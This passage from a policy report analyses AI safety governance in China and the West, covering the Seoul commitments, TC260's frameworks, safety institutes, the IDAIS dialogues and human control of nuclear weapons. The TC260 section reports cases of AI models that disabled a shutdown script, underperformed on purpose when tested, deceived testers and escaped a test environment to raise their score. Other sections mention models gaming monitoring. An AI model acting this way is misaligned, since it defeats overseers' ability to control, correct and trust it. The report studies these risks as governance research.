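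The translators evidently had foreign readers in mind. In the Chinese version, the companies say that keeping such promises is essential to winning the trust of "society", which the English version translates as "the international community". The English title also uses both "security" and "safety" for the single word *anquan*.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. The revision may have been only a plan for further work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign. DeepSeek's absence would be worrying if it had refused to sign. That same month, DeepSeek and other large developers reportedly disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments.

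In an announcement on the security news site Secrss, the academy promised more disclosure and testing to put the revision into practice. It has tested AI systems since April 2024, a month before Seoul, and works with the alliance to bring companies in. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists subjects including AI smartphones, development platforms and automated security tools. Most of these have little to do with whether a new model could help build a weapon or evade its operators.

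### Red and yellow lines in Shanghai

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a small social enterprise that works on catastrophic risks, issued a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It resembles a Western safety framework more than any other Chinese text does. Its red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines give early warning that a model is approaching one and needs stricter safeguards.

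The yellow line borrows explicitly from an American company's policy rather than from a summit declaration. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which sets out the laboratory's principle that safety should advance in step with capability, describes the yellow line as complementing and extending existing methods such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policies. A model above the line needs more rigorous checks than the basic tests that suffice below it.

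The laboratory also tested models, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the results in seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. Running the tests is a change in conduct, the last of the five steps, but the laboratory cannot stop another company's release, and its thresholds bind only developers that adopt them.

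Zhipu came closer to doing that in November 2026, when three of its staff and five people from Concordia AI wrote a companion framework for open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) adopts the red and yellow lines from the second version of the Shanghai framework, which cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Tse and colleagues then ask how a developer should apply these lines to a model it cannot monitor or withdraw.

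Tse and colleagues say developers of open models should take precautions at a lower level of capability than developers of closed models, who can still watch for abuse and block it. To decide how much caution a model needs, they consider where people will use it, who might misuse it, which capabilities would help a misuser, and how well society could withstand the harm.

The document acknowledges the drawbacks of openness, even though an open-model developer helped write it. It says that users can remove built-in labels from an open model, which undermines the labelling that Chinese law requires. It also warns that fine-tuning (further training on new data) can weaken a model's safeguards even when the user means no harm.

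The treatment of loss of control is harder to defend. Tse and colleagues adopt a red line for loss of control but leave it out of their list of risks, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Yet they include an ability to game monitoring after deployment among the flaws that could spread through many applications. If an openly released model had that flaw, its developer could not make every user install a corrected version. Open release therefore makes such behaviour harder to stop, even if it may not make it more likely. Tse and colleagues say they will add the risk if new evidence supports it.

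The document is guidance for open-model developers in general, so Zhipu's part in it is weaker than a promise to hold back a particular Zhipu model. It also came 21 months after the deadline Zhipu had accepted in Seoul.

### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

The Chinese government has its own AI Safety Governance Framework. It is voluntary guidance from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260 has revised the framework every September since 2024.

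TC260 wrote Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework (2024) to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative (SESEC, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, 2024). The framework divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise in its use. It also warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people.

Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework (2025) refined the classes of risk and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it discusses open models, social effects and catastrophic risks in more depth than the first version. TC260 also added a principle about trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory,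 called the move from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control a "major leap". Two months after the release, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) noted that TC260 had acknowledged both main routes to catastrophe, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and had called for shared guidelines on catastrophic risk.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific about how a model might escape control. TC260 warns that a model may obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and of models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. It also describes a model that broke out of its test environment and entered real outside systems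 to improve its score. TC260 does not name the developer, but it may mean an incident raised at the July dialogue that Brookings helped to run. Tanner and colleagues report that a participant there referred to a breach of Hugging Face's internal data during OpenAI's tests of unreleased models.

In the preface, TC260 also says that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction exceed what humans can foresee and control. No declaration from the main AI summits contains a statement this strong.

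The framework's grades differ from the thresholds in the Seoul commitments. TC260 grades risk by where and how widely people use a system, and by how intelligent it is. A Seoul threshold should describe when a specific model would pose an intolerable risk. The grades suit a regulator sorting thousands of applications, but they are less useful to a developer deciding whether to release one very capable model.

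Some of the contents also show how broad *anquan* is. TC260 lists deceptive models in the same chapter as the risk that certain countries will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software.

The framework's sponsors admit that testing is behind. After the release, Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre told CNR, a state media outlet, that regular specialist testing was urgently needed to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards. In the same report, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official from another drafting body described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. If the system works as described, it would give Chinese regulators more oversight of testing than the Seoul signatories promised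 anyone.

### Do the safety report's categories appear in Chinese law?

The published summary of the July dialogue does not identify the Chinese law said to contain the *International AI Safety Report*'s categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, or who made that claim.

The claim as stated is probably wrong. China had no general AI law at the time. On 31 July 2026, eight days after the dialogue, a spokesman for its main planning agency said the government would speed up work on one. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has an article on AI. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障*, describes it as supporting research and calling for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. This mandate is general and does not classify risks. The binding rules on deepfakes, generative AI and labels cover services, data and content.

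The participants may have been thinking of TC260's framework, which is not law but now has three classes of risk. Inherent risks roughly correspond to malfunctions, application risks include misuse, and secondary risks, like systemic risks, include effects on society. TC260 had two classes in September 2024 and moved to three in September 2025, after the first full safety report appeared.

The two classifications match only loosely, though. The safety report treats loss of control as a malfunction, while TC260 puts deceptive behaviour under inherent risks and escape from human control under secondary ones. TC260 also counts attacks on a model as an inherent risk, although the attacker is misusing the model. Chinese scientists helped to write the safety report, so it could plausibly have had some influence on TC260, but a committee could easily decide on its own to divide risks into flaws,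 uses and consequences.

### Who kept the promises

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 Seoul signers had published a frontier safety policy. The table combines that count with the list of missing companies in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Home of the signer | Published a frontier safety policy | Published something narrower | Published nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
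| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM | Inflection AI |
| China | None | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |
| Elsewhere | Cohere, G42, Naver | Samsung | Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute |

On this measure the American signers did far better than the Chinese ones. But Chinese developers were not the only ones that failed to publish, since Mistral, the leading French developer, also missed the deadline set for the Paris summit. The table also shows that the norm spread. Three developers had such policies before Seoul, and most of the others published theirs afterwards, although some had domestic reasons to do so.

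*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, and none reached 40 per cent. It quotes a clause from Meta's framework that shows how a firm promise can apply only in narrow circumstances. Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and it cannot reduce the risk. But a model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's threat scenarios, so Meta could argue that the promise does not apply if a rival's model already offers the same help.

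Leading Western developers test for severe risks before release and publish the results. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, some weeks before its safety documentation, and xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published its documentation in August. The companies had promised in Seoul to report on their models' limits and to assess risks before deployment. When the documentation is late, outsiders can't tell whether the tests were late too.

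Chinese developers disclosed less about severe risks. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and published safety tests in the journal *Nature* that September. The tests mostly covered harmful content, such as discrimination and help with crime. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave its highest grade, a C plus, to Anthropic and OpenAI. Zhipu and DeepSeek got a D, as did the American signers Meta and xAI, and Alibaba got a D minus.

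Evidence that anyone has held a model back is recent. In July 2026, the UN panel found that leading developers had begun to hold back models that exceed their own, unverified thresholds. This is the strongest sign that the Seoul promise, or the company policies behind it, can change conduct. A delay counts as evidence of this only if it has a safety reason. The American government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, but that does not show whether Anthropic would have kept its own promise.

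The same caution applies in China. Participants in the July dialogue saw Chinese developers moving to staged releases but attributed the change to commercial pressure. The closest Chinese equivalent to holding back for safety comes from a DeepSeek engineer, who said at Wuzhen that colleagues were limiting some abilities of the company's open models.

### Domestic rules or imported norms

Chinese developers have broadly done more where the law binds them than where they have only made a promise, as would be expected if they acted mainly on domestic regulation. Large platforms label AI-generated content, and companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must register and undergo tests that focus on the model's outputs. But none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments published its promised framework by the deadline or in the ten months that followed. If the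 imported norm were strong enough to change conduct by itself, at least one of them should have done so.

Domestic politics also explains why the state takes an interest. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that in July 2024, two months after Seoul, the Communist Party's leadership called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". But the party treated AI safety as a matter of public safety, like biological security and natural disasters, and that classification comes from China's own security doctrine.

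Regulation explains less of what Chinese experts write. No Chinese law required a yellow line modelled on Anthropic's policy, or a passage about models that deceive their testers. Those ideas came through research that both sides read. Chinese guidance on such risks also predates the Seoul commitments. In February 2024, TC260 told providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for the use of AI in making biological or chemical weapons. International influence is therefore clearest in risk analysis and weakest in decisions to release models.

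Legal requirements may also explain some Western frameworks. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and the EU's AI Act also imposes duties on providers of the most capable models. An American framework written in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of a voluntary norm. The twelve policies that METR counted are better evidence because they appeared before the Californian law took effect, although some companies may have been preparing for it or for the European rules.

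Chinese regulators have so far preferred to revise guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that after issuing its rules on generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration was in no hurry to issue further binding law and kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. That may be changing, as China's standards authority approved work in July 2026 on a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. The drafters could turn TC260's passages on agents that exceed their permissions into required tests. Chinese developers would then have a legal duty to check for a form of loss of control, a risk the alliance's voluntary commitments no longer mention.

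## Safety institutes and scientists' dialogues

Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in November 2023 so that governments would not have to rely on developers' judgement of their models. China launched a self-described counterpart in February 2025. By then, senior Chinese and Western scientists had been writing joint statements on AI risk for more than a year, and the Chinese body's founding text repeats several of their phrases.

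### The institutes and their network

The British institute was set up to evaluate advanced models, do research and help set standards. For example, it planned to test whether a language model makes it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) puts the British institute's budget at £50 million a year and its staff at more than 100. The American institute was part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and started with $10 million. Neither institute could demand access to a model or block its release, so both depended on agreements with developers.

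The American body has reached more of these agreements over time. Tanner and colleagues list agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026. But in June 2026 President Trump created a separate voluntary scheme for government access to models up to 30 days before release. The Treasury and the security agencies lead it, and NIST is only consulted.

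At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes. In its mission statement that November, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) listed Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not been part of the Seoul group. At the network's launch in San Francisco, NIST announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. According to Singer and colleagues, $3.8 million of the American money was to come through the US aid agency, which the Trump administration then gutted.

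The network's joint tests have mostly been about measurement methods. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, whether it invented facts, and performance in several languages. Llama was convenient because anyone could download it, so the testers had no company secrets to protect. Later exercises compared safeguards across ten languages and then examined AI agents, including whether they leak sensitive information.

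In 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network also dropped "Safety" in December, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In October 2026 the American body changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

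The work of these bodies changed less than their names. Singer and colleagues note that the American centre kept many of its core functions in 2025. The renamed network met in Seoul to continue writing guidance on evaluating models, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Australia even founded an "AI Safety Institute" in November 2025.

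### Whether China was invited

There is little public information about China's part in the network's meetings and joint tests. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes China's role only as "uncertain".

Lack of interest is the least likely explanation, because several Chinese groups competed to become the national institute during 2024. The one that emerged says its purpose is to represent China in dealings with safety institutes abroad.

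Kenya joined the network without having announced any details of a safety institute, so China's lack of an official one when the network began was not a good reason to leave it out. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the American think tank IAPS, had also identified government-linked Chinese bodies that did similar work, so a host who wanted China there could have invited one of them.

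The founders most likely left China out without formally excluding it. The network grew from the Seoul leaders' group, which consisted of the United States and its partners, and the American government hosted the launch. Individual members were more open. The British institute had approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore had worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on red-teaming. But UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) still listed the same ten members when the network changed its name, ten months after China had presented its counterpart.

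### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The idea of a Chinese institute came up publicly in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists at a BAAI conference responded warmly to remarks by Max Tegmark. That September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, publicly championed it.

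Its members are existing institutions, including BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and Tsinghua University, whose address and phone number the association uses. Unlike the others, the China Center for Information Industry Development has done little on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent industrial development among the many safety specialists. The association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first.

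| In mid-2025 | British institute | Chinese association |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | New body inside government | Network of existing institutions |
| Budget | £50 million a year | No dedicated budget apparent |
| Staff | More than 100 | No dedicated staff apparent |
| Main work | Testing, research, contacts abroad | Contacts abroad, advice to the government |
| Tests of frontier models | Yes | Only by some member bodies |
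| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with developers | None reported |

Singer and colleagues conclude that the association exists mainly to represent China abroad, and that the government probably backed it because it wanted to take part in global discussions. That sounds like copying the appearance of an institute. They still consider it a real victory for Chinese experts who had warned about catastrophic risks for years, because it gave them an official platform.

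Canada, France and India chose similar network structures, so China's choice of one is not evidence of a sham. It is more significant that China copied the part of an institute that talks to foreigners but left testing with the bodies that already did it. British methods still reached one of those bodies, without needing an agreement between governments. AI Frontiers reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, for its 2025 study of frontier risks.

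Singer and colleagues had named the July 2025 World AI Conference as an early test of the association's influence. The association hosted panels there on subjects such as verification and the risks of AI agents, and reissued the Chinese companies' safety commitments. That October, AI Frontiers still found no staff, budget or Chinese-language website for the association, although an official of China's main planning agency had publicly confirmed that the government backed the organization.

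In 2026 CnAISDA's member bodies have been more visible than the association itself. At a scientists' meeting in Singapore that May, staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes listed those institutes as their affiliations. The Chinese contributors listed CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua and other institutions, but none listed CnAISDA.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

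Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Russell teaches at Berkeley. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports five meetings so far. Participants sign IDAIS statements as individuals, so the statements bind no government.

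| Meeting | Main concern | Central proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development | Red lines that "mandate immediate termination" of a system |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Five specific red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good" | Early-warning thresholds and safety cases |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Systems that deceive their developers | Red lines that outsiders can verify |
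| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state groups | Testing and delayed release under a "legal compact" |

The wording for the Oxford meeting comes from *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Russell's research centre. The Beijing list, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was much more exact. Under it, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Nor should a system consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

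In Venice the scientists worked out how a government might enforce such a list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) defines an early-warning threshold as a level of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below that threshold. If a model exceeded it, the developer would have to present a safety case, a quantitative argument that the system is safe, and states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training or deployment continued.

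The London statement is narrower and more urgent. Its signatories expected non-state actors with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, according to the text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They considered delays particularly important for open-weight models. Yao and Zhang both signed, but the proposal for delays has not reached official Chinese policy. In the chair's statement from Shanghai three months later, as printed by Jiemian, the chair called open source a vital pathway to inclusive AI and asked for responsible development, but did not mention delays.

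### Phrases that reached a Chinese text

The association's founding document, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese, has several close matches with the IDAIS statements.

| Scientists' statement | Association's founding text, February 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| "cooperation on AI safety and governance is achievable despite geopolitical tensions" (Venice) | "cooperation on AI safety and governance despite geopolitical tensions" |
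| "testing, research and standards-setting" (Venice) | "evaluation, research, and standard setting" |
| "scientific consensus on risks and red lines" (Venice) | "scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" |
| "early-warning thresholds" (Venice) | "early warning thresholds" |
| "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" (Beijing) | "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" |

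Five matches in a short document can't be chance. The Chinese version of the last phrase is even closer to the scientists' wording, since it refers to the "means" of curbing "distribution".

The people who carried the wording include Yao, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises China's State Council. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks from AI* lists all four as signatories in both Beijing and Venice, and all four helped build the association. Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Xue's institute at Tsinghua hosted the event where the association presented the text.

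The drafters changed much of what they borrowed. They made the UN the central platform and added a passage on terrorists, extremists and organised criminals that resembles China's 2023 Initiative. They left out safety cases, independent audits and the idea of making market access depend on meeting global standards. The Chinese version also lacks the word "thresholds" and contains only a call for early warning about AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, so foreign readers got a firmer proposal than Chinese readers did. This is localisation in Acharya's sense, and the borrowing is well documented. But the document belongs to a government-backed association, and the Chinese state has not adopted it.

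The Venice statement probably also contributed to Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines, along with Anthropic's policy. Two of the laboratory's researchers, Yang Chao and Lu Chaochao, signed the statement. Three months later they co-wrote the paper that introduced the yellow line, which works the same way as an early-warning threshold. The laboratory then tested models against its yellow lines, so in this case a scientists' proposal did lead to changed conduct.

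At least one phrase probably travelled from China to the international group. In July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a paper, with Xue Lan as lead drafter, that described AI safety as a global public good. The Venice statement, which Xue signed, used the same phrase for its central idea two months later. "Global public good" is a common term in economics, so another participant could have suggested it independently.

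### Where the trail is only suggestive

It is much harder to show that the dialogues influenced China's leaders. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This account of a polite meeting comes from the organisers' side, and no official text has adopted the five red lines.

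In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. The official summary called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, language that China repeated at the World AI Conference in 2026. Singer and colleagues think the association's experts may have influenced this wording. But China's Emergency Response Law of 2007 already had chapters on preparedness, on monitoring and warning, and on response, so officials could have applied their usual approach to disasters to AI without drawing on any statement from Venice.

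In his speech at the 2026 conference, Xi Jinping explicitly mentioned "loss of control", a reference that DigiChina's *Forum* describes as new. The scientists had used the term for years, but so had Chinese standards bodies and the *International AI Safety Report*. China's older phrase about keeping AI under human control can't have come from the dialogues, because a committee chaired by Xue Lan published it in 2021, two years before the dialogues began.

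Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, signed the Beijing red lines two months before his company signed the Seoul commitments. The dialogue may have made him more willing to sign in Seoul, or he may have joined both because he was already concerned.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has brought together scientists from both sides, companies and government testers. Its first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, in April 2025, led to a list of research priorities, which a second meeting updated in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The World Internet Conference's safety report did not have this mix. All four founders of IDAIS are on the Singapore steering committee.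 No listed contributor represents the American government's testing centre.

The 2025 edition covered assessing risks, developing safe systems and controlling them after deployment. The new edition adds society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. They want developers to deliberately retrain open-weight models for harm before release, to find out what a malicious user could turn them into. They also want evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

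The document is explicitly about research, not policy, which helps explain why so many rivals could agree on it. It includes a companion report with ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making its actions traceable. The Chinese chair's statement from the same month has similar language about limits and tracing. Influence between Singapore and China could have gone either way, because the companion report also draws on Chinese rules and CAICT staff contributed to the consensus.

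### Why rivals do not test models together

A useful test reveals things that the owner of a model would rather hide. If American and Chinese testers examined each other's best unreleased models for hacking ability, they would have to coax the strongest performance out of each model, and the score would show how advanced the other side was. The choice of tasks would reveal which attacks the testers' own government knew about or feared. If the testers found a way round the safeguards, they would have a working attack on that model until the developer fixed it. Testing for biological risks is more dangerous still, because a good set of questions and answers can itself help somebody make a weapon.

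Both governments have reason to worry about AI dialogue. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials recommend talks partly because they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Because that argument is public, it may make Chinese officials wary of taking part. Americans worry that technical cooperation would improve Chinese capabilities with military uses. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports of technology to it. AI Frontiers notes that the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact but is sure to discourage it.

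Open models avoid part of the problem because nobody needs permission to test them. The American centre published its own evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. But Chinese testers can't examine the weights of closed American models in the same way.

Sharing methods is easier than sharing models. The London statement calls for the leading AI powers to develop their own testing capacity and exchange information about threats. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) likewise recommends a modest exchange of technical practices between the two governments, without negotiating over export controls or access to American models. The Venice scientists had hoped for more ambitious methods that would let states check a developer's safety claims without seeing its secrets. They called for research because the existing methods were not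 good enough.

CAICT also started from methods when it launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems, a plan to pool benchmarks, in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report the launch but do not name anyone who joined. Without a Western institute or a leading American developer, the plan would do little for testing between rivals. Shared benchmarks also lose value once developers can train their models on the questions.

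Even willing governments would have trouble deciding whom to send. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test models are often not the people with the power to make decisions. CnAISDA is an extreme case because it has eminent experts but no authority over developers.

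The US and Chinese governments have so far chosen dialogue over joint testing. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed that they agreed on an official AI dialogue during President Trump's visit to China in May 2026. By November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) was describing a formal dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents. Such a channel requires less of both sides than joint testing, because each government can warn the other about a failure without opening its models to inspection.

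## Human control of nuclear weapons and military AI

The United States and China have agreed on one specific limit to what AI may do. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is easier to trace from venue to venue than most safety norms because it is short, it concerns a single act and only nine governments could break it. However, when the UN General Assembly demanded human control in December 2025, the United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against the text, although all four say that they keep people in control of their own nuclear weapons.

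### From three allies to seven nuclear powers

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects what each nuclear power has said about human control of nuclear weapons. In January 2021, an American commission on AI recommended that key states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Britain promised in June 2022 to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised, in a joint paper to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use.

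American officials then asked China and Russia to make a similar statement. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, called the principle an "extremely important norm of responsible behaviour", according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. That September, the three allies' sentence reappeared almost word for word in the Blueprint for Action from a summit in Seoul on military AI. China did not endorse the Blueprint, but on 16 November Xi and Biden met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

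The Lima sentence covers less than the allies' version. If an AI system reads the radar data, judges that an attack is under way and recommends a response, a president who then gives the order has still made the decision. The allies also promised human involvement in "informing" that decision, which should cover the analysis. This difference may be why China accepted the Lima sentence but not the allies' version. Another possible reason is that China negotiated the Lima text as an equal, whereas three Western governments had written the Seoul text.

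| Nuclear power | What it has said | Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | UN nuclear AI resolution, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions (2022, again in 2026) | Endorsed | Against |
| Britain | Human political control at all times (2022) | Endorsed | Against |
| France | The joint paper of 2022, cited again in 2026 | Endorsed | Against |
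| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, with the United States) | Did not endorse | Abstained |
| Russia | Human judgement plays a decisive role (2026) | Did not endorse | Against |
| India | Nuclear decisions will remain under human control (2026) | Did not endorse | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Supports the principle and urges all nuclear powers to endorse it | Endorsed | Abstained |

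Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons, and both voted against the resolution. The Association lists no statement from either.

Pakistan provides the best evidence that the norm spread. It endorsed the Seoul text and cited other states' public commitments in a submission to the UN. It is hard to rule out that China would have taken its position without outside influence. Any leader with nuclear weapons guards the power to launch them, and Xi has no more reason than an American president to let software start a war. China had also called for human control of military AI in a position paper of December 2021, before the three allies wrote theirs. The American request probably changed what China was willing to say in public about nuclear weapons rather than what it believed.

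The US Congress wrote a version of the norm into the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, which says that the use of AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The Trump administration repeated the commitment in May 2026, though it had dropped much of Biden's AI policy. It is harder to tell whether the norm has changed conduct. No nuclear power had announced a plan to let AI decide on a launch, so there was no known plan to cancel, and outsiders cannot inspect the systems involved.

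### What human control leaves open

In 2012 the Pentagon defined a weapon with a human "in the loop" as one that needs an operator to select and authorise each target. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon but does not have to approve what it does.

Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s and often called the Dead Hand, shows how much this definition allows. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the leadership, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a bunker. Perimeter arguably keeps a human in the loop, because those officers would still have to act. But machines would have gathered the evidence and triggered the transfer of authority to junior officers, who would have almost no time to decide and nobody to consult.

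AI could cause a similar problem even if it has no control over launch. In the preamble to the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), governments warn that AI could distort the information leaders receive and shorten the time they have to respond. They also mention automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A president with ten minutes to decide may have little choice but to trust that output.

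The Arms Control Association finds that the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations. As of July 2026, the main nuclear powers were not discussing how to put the principle of human control into practice.

### Why supporters of the principle voted against the resolution

Mexico introduced the resolution after consultations that began in July 2025. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear powers to publish policies affirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and to report voluntarily to "relevant forums" on how they carry out those policies. The preamble quotes both the Lima statement and the wording of the 2022 paper, which shows that the resolution borrowed from them.

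The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* records that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

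France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered also for Britain and the United States, gives one reason for voting no: the resolution said too little about the potential benefits of AI. France then repeated the three countries' commitment to human control. The complaint is partly fair, because the only benefits the text mentions concern nuclear disarmament, such as better verification. Other countries made the same point without voting no. Japan abstained, and Switzerland voted in favour but said AI might help reduce the risk of nuclear war (the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025)).

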